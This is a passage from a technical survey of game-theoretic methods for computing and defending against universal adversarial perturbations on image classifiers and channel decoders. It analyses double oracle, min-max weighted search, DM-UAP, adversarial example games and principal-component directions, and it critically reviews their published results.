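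Their results support keeping a large and varied store of perturbations, but the method also takes more gradient steps and selects harder perturbations than universal adversarial training. In separate runs with patches, larger stores consistently helped. The method has no convergence guarantee.

### Double oracle and other descendants

Fictitious play gives every past action equal weight, including poor early ones. The double oracle method, which McMahan and others introduced in 2003, calculates better weights. It keeps a short list of actions for each player, computes the payoff for every pair and solves this small game exactly, usually by linear programming. Each player then adds a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix, and the process stops when neither player can improve their payoff by adding one.

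In the threshold game, the first two rounds of fictitious play produce the shifts 0, 1.5 and −1.5 and the thresholds 0, 0.75 and −0.75. Solving the three-by-three game limited to these choices gives a solution in which the attacker plays the shifts 1.5 and −1.5 with equal probability, and the classifier plays the thresholds 0.75 and −0.75 with equal probability. This solution is already an equilibrium of the full game, whereas fictitious play only approaches it.

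In *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the method to train classifiers against per-input attacks. Like Pérolat's team, they had to limit the number of networks in memory, but they did so by discarding those that contributed little to the mix. They report that the resulting classifiers were more accurate under FGSM and PGD attacks than the networks they started from. A universal version would be easier to run in one respect, because each entry in the attacker's list would be a single perturbation.

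Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, has its own versions of double oracle and fictitious play. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) uses a form of double oracle that finds best responses through training. Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, trains one network to find best responses and a second to imitate the first's behaviour over its whole history. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), an adversary that mixes the two networks' strategies reduces cycling and makes training more stable.

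The same idea suggests a better way to compress Pérolat's collection of classifiers: one network could learn to reproduce the average of their predicted probabilities. The cross-entropy of averaged probabilities is never higher than the average of the separate cross-entropies, so a network that reproduced the average perfectly would do at least as well as the random draw when cross-entropy is the payoff. It would need the past networks, or a record of their predictions, only during training.

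When the networks are fixed, only the attacker needs to learn. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) handles this case with multiplicative weights. The procedure assigns each network a weight and computes the best perturbation against the weighted mix. It then raises the relative weights of the networks it failed to fool and repeats, so each new perturbation is aimed mainly at the networks that have been hardest to fool.

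## Searching against the hardest images and altered networks

Multiplicative weights make the attacker focus on the networks that have been hardest to fool. A search for a universal perturbation can similarly give more weight to images that keep their original labels. In game terms, an opponent who wants the perturbation to fail chooses these weights. Other methods let the opponent alter the images, the network's weights or the entire network. The attacker simulates this opponent during the search, hoping that a perturbation that succeeds against it will also succeed on new images and new networks.

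### Weights on the images

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, compute one perturbation for K images at a time. Let Fᵢ(v) be the correct label's lead over the best other label when v is added to image i, so that v fools the image once Fᵢ(v) falls below zero. An ordinary search would minimise the average lead. This one minimises a weighted average, and the opponent picks the weights p₁, …, p_K that make it as large as possible:

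min over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of max over p of [ Σ pᵢFᵢ(v) − (γ/2) · ‖p − 1/K‖² ]

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The set of all such lists of weights is called the simplex, and 1/K stands for the list in which every image has the same weight.

Without the second term, the opponent would always put all the weight on the image with the largest lead, which would make the search unstable. If two images have leads of 3.1 and 3.0, the first gets all the weight, and after one small step of v the second may get all of it. The second term, the regulariser, penalises uneven weights. A very large γ brings back the plain average, and γ = 0 leaves only the worst image. In between, the opponent's best response spreads weight over two images only if their leads differ by less than γ.

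The algorithm doesn't solve for the best response. It alternates one gradient step for v with one for p:

1. v ← Π( v − α · Σ pᵢ∇Fᵢ(v) )
2. b = p + β · ( F(v) − γ(p − 1/K) )
3. p ← max( 0, b − μ )

Here F(v) is the list of leads. The third step projects b onto the simplex, which means it replaces b with the nearest valid list of weights. It does this by subtracting the same number μ from every entry and setting negative results to zero. Repeatedly halving an interval quickly finds the μ that makes the weights add up to 1.

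Suppose three images have equal weights, with β = 1/50 and γ = 4, the settings Wang's team used for universal perturbations. Suppose also that the leads after the first step of v are 12, 3 and −9, so v fools the classifier on only the third image. The penalty has no effect yet because the weights are equal, and each entry of b is 1/3 plus a fiftieth of the lead. The entries add up to 1.12, so μ has to remove 0.04 from each to bring the total to 1.

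| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead after the first step of v | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| b | 0.573 | 0.393 | 0.153 |
| New weight | 0.533 | 0.353 | 0.113 |
| Lead after the second step of v | 10 | 2 | −11 |
| b | 0.717 | 0.392 | −0.089 |
| New weight | 0.663 | 0.337 | 0 |

In the second round, the penalty reduces the first image's push from 10 to 9.2. The third image's entry falls below zero, so its weight becomes zero and μ = 0.055 is calculated from the other two. The third image does not affect the next step of v unless its weight becomes positive again.

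### Convergence and results

The convergence theorem assumes that the allowed perturbations form a compact convex set, such as a norm ball, and that the gradient of each Fᵢ changes by at most L times the distance v moves. If α ≤ 1/L and β < 1/γ, the algorithm approaches a first-order stationary point at a rate proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. Liu and colleagues' paper on gradient-free search defines this as a point where a gradient step followed by projection leaves each player's variable unchanged.

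The proof needs the regulariser because it gives the opponent a single best response that changes smoothly with v. But the loss in the experiments doesn't strictly meet the smoothness assumption, because the lead has a kink wherever a different label becomes the runner-up. A stationary point can also be a poor solution, as in any gradient search on a deep network.

To test the method, the team randomly divided 10,000 test images into small groups and computed a perturbation for each group in 20 steps. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from the 2021 version, *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is for equal weights and the second for adjusted weights. A group counts as a success only if the perturbation makes the network misclassify every image in it.

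| Network | Images, groups of 5 | Whole groups of 5 | Images, groups of 10 | Whole groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNNs | 82.8% → 85.0% | 40.2% → 55.7% | 71.2% → 65.6% | 4.5% → 11.8% |
| LeNetV2 | 88.3% → 91.2% | 55.0% → 63.6% | 72.0% → 82.9% | 8.9% → 25.1% |
| VGG-16 | 88.7% → 89.0% | 55.2% → 63.3% | 85.9% → 79.1% | 22.4% → 30.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.8% → 71.2% | 19.6% → 33.7% | 59.0% → 45.5% | 0.4% → 2.4% |

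The paper reports an average improvement of 35.21% for groups of five. This is a relative gain in whole-group success, and the absolute gain is 11.6 percentage points.

Adjusted weights always raised whole-group success, but with groups of ten they lowered the share of images fooled on three of the four networks. On MNIST, where the 2019 version also reports results, the share fell on three of four networks with groups of only four. The likely reason is that some images cannot be fooled within the budget. Such an image keeps the largest lead however v changes, so the opponent keeps raising its weight, and v then fails on other images that it could have fooled. If the goal is a high fooling ratio, it is better to ignore the images that cannot be fooled.

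The experiment also provides little evidence about universal perturbations in the usual sense, because the team computed each perturbation for at most ten images and scored it on those same images. When a perturbation is computed for thousands of images, it is unlikely to fool them all, and the worst image is a poor guide to the rest.

The baseline may also have been too weak. The lead has a floor at −50, so an image that v has already fooled keeps attracting effort until a wrong label is 50 ahead. A tighter cap would free that effort without any opponent. Wang's team tried a cap only in another setting, where they used the same formula with K networks in place of K images to find per-input perturbations that fool four networks at once:

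| Weights on the networks | MNIST, all four fooled | CIFAR-10, all four fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Equal, with a cap on each loss | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| Fixed at the adjusted search's average | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Adjusted during the search | 90.2% | 84.4% |

The cap alone produced over half of the gain on MNIST and about 40% of it on CIFAR-10. Adjusting the weights during the search still worked better than starting with good weights and keeping them fixed.

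The final weights can also identify the hardest images. In an example with three groups of five MNIST digits, the image with the largest weight in each group was the one that needed the largest ℓ∞ budget for a per-input attack. These tended to be boldly written digits. The search takes only 1.31 times as long as the version with equal weights, so a tester can run it just for this ranking.

### Moving each image towards certainty

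AT-UAP keeps the images equally weighted but lets the opponent change them. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, a paper from 2022, write the search as

max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε₁ of E[ min over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε₂ of L(θ, x′ + v, y) ]

The opponent runs a per-input attack in reverse, taking ten small gradient steps that make the network more certain of the correct label. The attacker then has to overcome that certainty. Li's team expects this to remove from v the weak features that work only with particular images, leaving a pattern strong enough to dominate any image.

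A linear classifier shows the limits of this reasoning. If the label is the sign of w·x + b, moving an image a distance ε₂ directly away from the decision boundary increases |w·x + b| by ε₂‖w‖, whatever v is. The perturbation must then be larger to flip the label, but its most effective direction is unchanged. So if the opponent improves v, the improvement depends on something a linear two-label classifier lacks, such as curved boundaries or many labels.

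Along with the opponent, the search uses a different loss, the negative of the correct label's logit, so raising the loss lowers that logit. It also adds a consistency term that favors a v that produces similar logits on different images. This term, which the search tries to lower, is the logarithm of det(AᵀA), where the columns of A are the logit vectors for the images in a batch, each scaled to length 1. For two images, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity of their logits, so the term is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and about −1.7 when c is 0.9.

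The table gives average fooling ratios on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with a budget of 10. In the noise rows, Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 norm replaces the opponent's changes.

| What the search adds v to | With photographs | Without photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey image | – | 45.1% |
| Gaussian noise in place of the opponent | 93.1% | 31.8% |
| Opponent, no consistency term | 94.4% | 86.7% |
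| Opponent and consistency term | 94.9% | 88.0% |

With photographs, the opponent improves on noise by at most 1.8 points, and some of that improvement may come from the consistency term. Most of the method's strength must therefore come from the ordinary parts of the search.

Without photographs, the same ten steps are responsible for most of the result, but the "opponent" is better understood as a source of data. The steps start from a grey image with a little noise and move it towards a randomly chosen label. This produces stand-in images for the search, much as class impressions do, and the diversity of the labels makes the images varied.

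Using the photographs in the search sometimes makes perturbations transfer less well to other networks. Perturbations computed on AlexNet did better on all four other networks without the photographs than with them, for example 62.0% against 47.3% on GoogLeNet. Li's team suggests that the search overfits the photographs. For perturbations computed on ResNet-152, however, the photographs improved transfer to three of the four other networks.

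The released code is a safer starting point for rebuilding AT-UAP than the printed formulas, which contain errors. Two minus signs in the image update cancel, so the update as printed raises the loss it is meant to lower. In the version without photographs, the formula for the opponent's growing distance uses the budget for v where it should use the opponent's own limit. With that corrected, the distance grows from 14 to 20 in the first 50 of 1,000 steps and then stays constant. The paper gives no unit for the limit of 4 used with photographs. If the unit is grey levels, the limit would average about a hundredth of a level per number in the image.

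A more important difference between the formula and the algorithm is that the image update, as printed, uses the loss on x′ alone, without v. The opponent therefore makes the network more confident about the clean image and never responds to the perturbation.

### Altering the network as well

DM-UAP, the strongest method in the 2025 comparison of gradient searches, has an opponent that does respond. Its moves include the network's weights as well as the images:

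max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of min over θ′ near θ of min over x′ near x of L(θ′, x′ + v, y)

with the loss averaged over the building images. The search repeats three steps:

1. **Model step.** With the current v on the images, change the network's weights to lower the loss, staying within a neighbourhood of the original weights θ.
2. **Data step.** With the altered network, change the images to lower the loss further, again within a neighbourhood of the originals.
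3. **Perturbation step.** Change v to raise the loss for this new pair of network and images, and project it back to the budget.

The model step resembles a brief round of universal adversarial training, but it serves the attacker, who wants a better v rather than a hardened network. The final test uses the original network and unaltered images.

Suppose one perturbation gives an average loss of 6 on the original network and images, but the opponent can reduce this to 1. Another gives a loss of 5, which the opponent can reduce only to 4. Plain gradient ascent would select the first perturbation, and DM-UAP would select the second. The hope is that a loss that stays high under these deliberate changes will also stay high on new images, and perhaps on another network.

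Choi and Farnia showed that an opponent free to choose any weights could often cancel v completely, so the neighbourhoods have to be limited. DM-UAP starts with small neighbourhoods and enlarges them during the search, an approach called curriculum learning. Li and colleagues use a growing distance because an opponent that is too strong at the start can keep the search from converging.

When 10,000 images were used to build the perturbation, DM-UAP had an average fooling ratio of 95.92% over the five older convolutional networks, compared with 94.98% for gradient aggregation. Its lead was only 0.04 points on ResNet-152 and averaged about 1.2 points on the other four.

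With 500 images, the average gain was 12.1 points, from 77.9% to about 90%, which is close to the 91.7% that capped gradient ascent reaches with 10,000 images. The altered networks and images apparently supply much of the variety that a small set lacks. The gain is the best evidence that an opponent can improve a universal search, because it is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

The 2025 team also reports better transfer to other networks. But an altered copy of VGG-16 is still a VGG-16, so the model step covers only a small part of the difference between architectures. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) addresses that difference more directly for per-input attacks. In the attack based on its theory, the attacker collects varied surrogate networks, then uses a min-max search to find an adversarial example whose neighbours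 also fool them. A universal search could borrow both steps, with v replacing the single example.

DM-UAP needs more computation per update than plain gradient ascent. Even with one gradient step per move, each round takes three gradient calculations instead of one, and the search has to keep an altered copy of the weights in memory.

### A generator against a class of classifiers

The opponent can also be a network trained from scratch. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, consider an attacker who can't query the target and knows only what class of networks it belongs to, such as a particular architecture, and has data similar to its training set. The attacker trains a generator g and a representative classifier f against each other:

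max over g of min over f of E[ L(f, g(x, y, z), y) ] + λ · E[ L(f, x, y) ]

The generator takes an image x, its label y and a random input z, and returns an altered image within the budget, so the attack is specific to each input. The classifier may be any network in the class, so it can adapt completely to the generator. At the optimum, the generator produces the images that are hardest to classify, even for the best-adapted classifier.

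The second term rewards the classifier for accuracy on clean images. Bose's team found that the most effective attacks required a non-zero λ, because a real target normally has to classify clean images accurately too.

A universal version would need this term even more. In the earlier threshold game, with inputs at −1 and +1, suppose the attacker can use shifts of up to 2.5 and commits first to 2.5. The shifted inputs are at 1.5 and 3.5, and a threshold of 2.5 classifies both correctly. If clean accuracy counts equally, that threshold also mislabels the clean input at +1. A threshold of 0 classifies both clean inputs correctly but mislabels the shifted input at 1.5. No threshold classifies all four inputs correctly, so the attacker can now force an error with one fixed shift.

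### When the generator's game has an equilibrium

Bose and colleagues prove that the order of play makes no difference under four conditions. The loss must be convex in the classifier's output, the distance that defines the budget must be convex, the generator must be able to produce any allowed attack, and the class of classifiers must be convex. The last condition means averaging the outputs of two classifiers in the class gives another classifier in the class. It holds for linear classifiers on fixed features and for the class of all functions, but not for neural networks of a fixed architecture. Bose and colleagues argue that neural networks come close enough to meeting it to make the equilibrium a sensible target. However, training the generator and classifier by gradient steps is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

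For linear classifiers with labels y of 1 and −1, the equilibrium has a simple form. The strongest ℓ∞ attack on a classifier with weights w lowers the lead y·w·x by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The best classifier w* therefore minimises the average of

log( 1 + exp( −y·w·x + ε‖w‖₁ ) )

and, if no entry of w* is zero, the best generator adds −y · ε · sign(w*) to each image. With w* = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, every positive input moves by (−0.1, 0.1) and every negative input by (0.1, −0.1), which lowers each lead by 0.3.

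This is a universal direction, like the one in Goodfellow's attack on handwritten 3s and 7s. In a two-dimensional example with more flexible classifiers, the best attack pushed the corners of two crescents together instead of shifting each class uniformly. An attacker limited to a fixed shift loses more as the classifier becomes more flexible.

The condition about zero entries also excludes the important case where the best robust classifier ignores weak features completely, as in the game that Balcan's team studied. The formula then doesn't determine how the generator should shift those features.

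On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels, the generator transferred better than earlier per-input methods. Starting from a VGG-16, it caused error rates of 85% to 98% on networks of five architectures, compared with 59% to 65% for the best earlier method. Starting from a ResNet-18, its lead averaged under 8 percentage points. Against a network trained on PGD examples, it raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%, though the best earlier method reached 17.2%. The team did not scale the method to ImageNet, which they called a major challenge.

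### Which of these are games

Liu and colleagues point out that a min-max solution corresponds to a Nash equilibrium for some problems but not in general. The weighted search is a case where the two may differ. The game is zero-sum, with compact sets of moves and a continuous payoff, so a mixed equilibrium exists, but it may require the attacker to randomize over several perturbations. Suppose there are two images and only two perturbations. The first perturbation gives one image a lead of −5 and the other a lead of 5, and the second reverses these leads. If the attacker always uses the same perturbation, the opponent will put most weight on the image that survives it. The attacker does better by choosing between them with equal probability, which brings the expected lead on each image to zero. The algorithm returns one fixed v, so it can't represent that equilibrium. It seeks a perturbation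 with the best worst-case score, which is a weaker solution concept, and the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that it finds one.

*Adversarial Example Games* shows that its game has a true equilibrium when the class of classifiers is convex. The argument doesn't depend on the generator seeing the image, so it should extend to a generator that draws universal perturbations at random, at least for linear classifiers on continuous features. The practical version uses two neural networks with the same players and payoffs, but an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

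DM-UAP also has players with opposite payoffs, and one could define an equilibrium for it, but the equilibrium would be of little interest because the target network and its images stay fixed during the attack. The neighbourhoods are tuning choices, and the method is judged by its fooling ratio against the fixed network. DM-UAP uses the max-min form to avoid overfitting. AT-UAP is even less like a game, because its opponent's choices don't depend on v.

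### When the extra computation pays

With plenty of images and full access to the target, a simulated opponent adds little. DM-UAP's 0.94-point lead over Liu and colleagues' gradient aggregation disappears when they add momentum to their method. A tester can try capped gradient ascent first and run the longer search with a simulated opponent only if the network appears to resist.

DM-UAP is worth the time it takes when images are scarce, though the KAIST team's cosine loss with crops and flips is a quicker alternative. When no images are available, AT-UAP's stand-ins for them are well worth ten extra gradient steps. If the aim is to make one perturbation work on every member of a small fixed set, the weighted search takes about a third more time but optimises directly for that aim.

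*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) argues more broadly that attacks generalise poorly if they optimise only the perturbation, because they ignore how it interacts with other variables. The 500-image results support this for universal perturbations, but the 10,000-image results suggest that enough data largely compensates for ignoring those interactions.

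Adding random noise is an alternative to using an opponent, and it takes less computation. In *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add noise during the search and prove a bound on the search's stability, meaning how much the perturbation depends on the particular images used to build it. The bound falls exponentially at first, then rises slowly towards a fixed limit. A new method with an opponent should therefore have to beat both a longer plain search and a search that replaces the opponent's moves with random changes of equal size, each using the same number of gradient calculations as the new method.

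## Fixing the direction and varying the strength

An attacker who adds the same v to every image runs the risk that the classifier will learn to subtract it. Choi and Farnia try to prevent this by fixing only the direction of the perturbation. Their attacker picks one vector δ of length 1 and adds τδ to each input, where the strength τ can be anything from −ε to ε and can differ from one input to the next:

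max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of (1/n) · Σ [ max over |τᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f, xᵢ + τᵢδ, yᵢ) ]

Varying the strength gives a weaker kind of universality, because the attacker has to see each new image and find a strength for it. Choi and Farnia find the strength by gradient ascent on τ, which requires the correct label and access to the network. An attacker without gradients could try a few strengths and see which one works.

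The extra freedom also makes random noise more effective. If a random vector fools a network on 10% of images, its reverse probably fools it on about 10% too, and an attacker who can choose between them for each image may fool it on close to 20%. A fair control for a universal direction is therefore a random direction with the same choice of strengths.

In the threshold game with inputs at −1 and +1 and shifts of up to 1.5, an attacker who commits to one shift for both inputs causes no error, but one who can choose the sign for each input always causes an error of at least 1/2. The second attacker can move the negative input to 0.5 and the positive input to −0.5, and no threshold classifies both correctly.

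In more dimensions, if δ is known, the classifier can also be designed to ignore that direction. Replacing x with x − (δ·x)δ removes the component along δ, so the perturbation has no effect at any strength. If the first layer is fully connected with weights W, replacing W with W − (Wδ)δᵀ does the same thing. In the threshold game, this would remove the classifier's only input, so it could only guess, but a photograph would lose just one of its 150,528 dimensions. Jetley and colleagues' results suggest that networks rely on such directions, though a retrained network might get much of the same information from the remaining dimensions.

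### From the mean gradient to the top component

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at image i. A small perturbation v raises the loss on that image by about v·gᵢ, so it raises the average loss by about v·ḡ, where ḡ is the mean of the gradients. To first order, the best fixed perturbation therefore points along ḡ.

For a universal direction, Choi and Farnia replace the limit on τ with a penalty of (λ/2)τ². The gain on image i is then about

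τ(δ·gᵢ) − (λ/2)τ²

which is largest at τ = (δ·gᵢ)/λ, where it equals (δ·gᵢ)²/(2λ). Squaring removes the sign, so gradients that point in opposite directions no longer cancel. The best δ maximises the average of (δ·gᵢ)², which makes it the top eigenvector of the matrix

(1/n) · Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

This vector is also called the top principal component of the gradients. (Software for principal component analysis usually subtracts the mean first. Here that would discard any push that all the images share.)

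Suppose four images have the gradients (3, 0), (−3, 0.6), (3, 0.6) and (−3, 0). Their mean is (0, 0.3), so the best fixed perturbation of length 1 is (0, 1), which raises the average loss by 0.3. The average outer product of the gradients is a matrix with 9 and 0.18 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top component is (1, 0). With strengths of 1, −1, 1 and −1, this direction raises the loss by 3 on every image. With a strength of 1 on every image, the increases and decreases cancel, so the average loss doesn't change.

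The approximation is accurate only for small steps. If the gradient changes by at most ρ times the distance moved, and λ is greater than ρ, the true gain lies between (δ·gᵢ)²/(2(λ + ρ)) and (δ·gᵢ)²/(2(λ − ρ)). When λ = 3ρ, the upper bound is twice the lower. The penalty also changes the problem slightly, because under a strict limit of ε the first-order gain would be ε|δ·gᵢ|, without the square. With the square, an image whose gradient is ten times as long gets a hundred times the weight.

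Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, avoid this imbalance by scaling each gradient to length 1. Let s be the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of these scaled gradients. They prove that for any α below √s, at least

1 − (1 − s)/(1 − α²)

of inputs have a scaled gradient whose component along the top eigenvector is α or more, in one direction or the other. With s = 0.8 and α = 0.5, that is 73% of inputs. If the boundary is nearly flat, reaching it along the shared direction takes at most twice as long a step for these inputs as reaching it along their own gradients. On a small network trained to separate handwritten 0s from 8s, the largest eigenvalue was far above the rest, as the argument requires.

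Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that the loss gradient at any point is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so it lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes. This partly explains why gradients might share directions, but the subspace can change from image to image, so it doesn't guarantee a direction that works for all of them.

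### Computing the direction

Choi and Farnia find the top component with a stochastic version of the power method:

1. Draw a mini-batch of B images and compute their gradients gᵢ, with no perturbation added.
2. Update δ to δ + (α/B) · Σ (δ·gᵢ)gᵢ, where α is the step size.
3. If δ is longer than 1, scale it back to length 1.

In the four-image example, ten updates with α = 0.1, each using all the images, turn δ from (0.1, 0.9) almost fully towards (1, 0), so that its first entry is about 57 times its second. δ has to start at a random value because an update leaves δ = 0 unchanged.

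Choi and Farnia's method works on the loss, so it needs labels but doesn't require choosing a layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets' attack in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) works on a hidden layer instead.

They also tried to solve the original problem directly, alternating several gradient steps on the strengths with one on δ. On CIFAR-10, this method did worse than the approximation on all six networks. For VGG-19, its fooling ratio was 46.8%, compared with 71.2% for the top component. The direct search can get stuck at a poor solution, whereas the top component is the exact answer to a simpler problem.

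### An equilibrium with one direction

Choi and Farnia's second theorem concerns the approximate game, in which the payoff is the clean loss plus η times the average of (δ·gᵢ)². For each network f, define the matrix

M(f) = L(f) · I + (η/n) · Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where L(f) is the average clean loss and I is the identity matrix. The theorem assumes that the set of these matrices, over all networks in the family, is convex and compact. It also assumes that the largest eigenvalue is unique for every network that minimises it. Under these conditions, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker always plays the same direction.

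In the proof, the attacker draws directions δ at random, and the matrix Δ, the average of δδᵀ, describes the draw. The payoff is then the trace of M(f)Δ, which is linear in both matrices, so a standard minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The attacker's best response uses only directions with the largest eigenvalue of M(f). If one direction has this eigenvalue, the attacker has no reason to randomise. If r perpendicular directions share it, the attacker draws from the r-dimensional space they span.

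Deep networks are unlikely to meet the convexity condition. For any two networks, the family would have to contain a third whose matrix is the average of theirs, and averaging weights or outputs doesn't produce such a network. The condition can fail even for one training image made of three numbers. For example, two networks might have the same clean loss but gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The average of their matrices has two equal eigenvalues above the third. No network can have this matrix, because a single image can raise only one eigenvalue above the others. Compactness is a milder requirement. Bounded weights are enough if the gradients vary continuously with the weights, but this continuity condition excludes networks whose activation functions have kinks.

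Choi and Farnia's plots show a unique top singular value for every network they examined, but those networks were trained in the ordinary way. The theorem requires a unique largest eigenvalue in a network trained to make that eigenvalue small. This training objective favors lowering the largest eigenvalue until it meets the next one, so ties are most likely in the networks the theorem covers.

The theorem, even where it holds, doesn't show that the attacker does much damage. If the family includes networks that ignore the equilibrium direction, the equilibrium payoff cannot exceed the clean loss of the best such network. The attacker therefore gains at most the increase in clean loss from ignoring one direction, which may be small for photographs. Since the theorem gives little reason to expect good transfer, the case for universal directions depends on the experiments.

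### Fooling ratios

Choi and Farnia set the ℓ2 budget at 10% of the average image's norm, compared with about 4% in the 2017 tests. These are their ImageNet fooling ratios:

| Network | Direction, strength chosen per image | Direction, constant strength | Gradient-based universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.7% | 93.6% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 92.2% | 56.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.0% | 87.2% | 67.9% |
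| CaffeNet | 96.3% | 92.6% | 76.9% |
| VGG-19 | 94.6% | 92.2% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 95.2% | 92.7% | 78.8% |

The middle column is the most surprising. At constant strength, the direction is an ordinary universal perturbation, yet on every network it comes within four points of the version with free strengths. Most of the advantage over the gradient-based perturbation therefore doesn't come from varying the strength. The first-order theory doesn't explain this, since a constant strength gains nothing in the four-image example. Curved boundaries might explain it, because a step in either direction can cross a curved boundary.

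A weak baseline is another likely reason. Capped gradient ascent averages about 92% on older networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, which allows an ℓ2 norm of at most 3,880. Choi and Farnia's gradient-based perturbation reached only 79.8% on VGG-19. A stronger search for a fixed perturbation might close most of the gap.

An earlier test of a similar method also gave much lower figures. *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) computed the top component of 64 scaled gradients and added it at constant strength. At 14.2% of the average norm, the perturbation fooled VGG-19 on 38% of images and ResNet-50 on 28%. Using 1,024 images made little difference. Part of the gap may come from how each team measured norms. Kamath's team measured them after the usual rescaling of pixel values, which makes their largest perturbation about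 3,700 in grey levels, whereas 10% of the norm before rescaling would be about 5,000. The constant-strength figures above need caution until someone runs both versions on the same networks.

On smaller images, a constant strength sometimes gives a higher fooling ratio than free strengths, but free strengths are the stronger attack by accuracy, which they lower further in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and dataset. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, the fooling ratio is 91.8% with constant strength and 87.0% with free strengths, while accuracy under attack is 7.4% and 5.9%. The two measures can disagree because the free strengths are chosen to raise the loss on the correct label. This can leave an already wrong label unchanged, and the fooling ratio doesn't count those images.

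### Similarity and transfer

Directions computed on different ImageNet networks had cosine similarities between 0.13 and 0.35 in absolute value. The gradient-based perturbations were almost perpendicular, with similarities of at most 0.01. Two random vectors with this many dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.003, so the directions are more closely aligned than random vectors would be.

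The published signs are less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the similarities are −0.70 between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, 0.73 between ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, and 0.54 between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. No three vectors can have these similarities, because the two ResNet directions would be 134° apart, but their angles to DenseNet's direction, 57° and 43°, allow at most about 100° between them. This is probably because a principal component has no preferred sign, so separate runs can return opposite vectors. The sign matters only at constant strength, where both signs are again worth testing.

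Choi and Farnia's transfer score reduces to the fooling ratio on the target network. On ImageNet, the directions scored higher than the fixed gradient-based perturbations for all 30 pairs of different source and target networks, averaging 63% against 42%. Part of this lead arose because the directions were already more effective on the source networks. When transferred, the directions kept about 67% of their source-network score and the fixed perturbations about 59%.

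The advantage disappears on Tiny ImageNet, where both methods average 84% and the fixed perturbation does better for 18 of the 30 pairs. On ImageNet, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet had the least similar directions, yet transfer between them was 71% one way and 76% the other.

The definition also doesn't specify which network is used to choose the strengths. If the attacker chooses them using the target network's gradients, the test isn't black-box. A tester should choose the strengths on the surrogate, or count the queries needed to find them on the target.

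### Radio signals and channel decoders

Sadeghi and Larsson used the top component at constant strength before Choi and Farnia did. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), attacked a network that identifies how a radio signal is encoded. They computed a perturbation from 50 signals in 0.3 seconds, while the 2017 algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds. With a tenth of the signal's power, the perturbation halved the network's accuracy. A version computed on a different network and shifted randomly in time reduced accuracy nearly as much. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (2021) extended the method to networks that output transmission power levels instead of labels.

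Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, applied it to transformers that recover a message from a noisy transmission. They averaged the loss over random noise to remove kinks, because the theory requires a smooth loss. They proved that the estimated component approaches the true one as the number of samples grows, if the two largest eigenvalues differ. The bound is loose. For the gradients in the four-image example, it takes about 18,000 samples to guarantee an angle below 6° between the estimated and true components with 95% probability.

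The table shows how often the CrossMPT decoder failed on 60-bit messages encoded as 121 bits, at the lowest noise level tested. All perturbations had the same size limit.

| Perturbation | Messages per failure |
|---|---|
| None | 17,000 |
| Random | 3,800 |
| Gradient-based universal | 510 |
| Top component, constant strength | 190 |
| Per-input PGD | 30 |

The top component did more damage than the gradient-based perturbation for both decoders, all four codes and all three noise levels. This supports Choi and Farnia's constant-strength results, although Farnia co-wrote both papers. The stated size limit, a thousandth of the received signal's norm, is harder to accept. The channel noise has about half the signal's amplitude, so adding random noise that small should hardly matter, yet failures became more than four times as frequent. This suggests that the perturbations were larger than stated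 or that something else changed between the runs.

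## Hardening a network and checking that it worked

Most of the attacks described so far target networks trained only on clean images. The usual defence is to train on perturbed images as well. For universal perturbations, this can take little more time than ordinary training.

### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues update one perturbation v along with the network, in two steps per batch:

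1. Add v to every image and take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss.
2. With the new weights, compute the gradient g of the average loss with respect to v, and replace v with Π( v + ε · sign(g) ).

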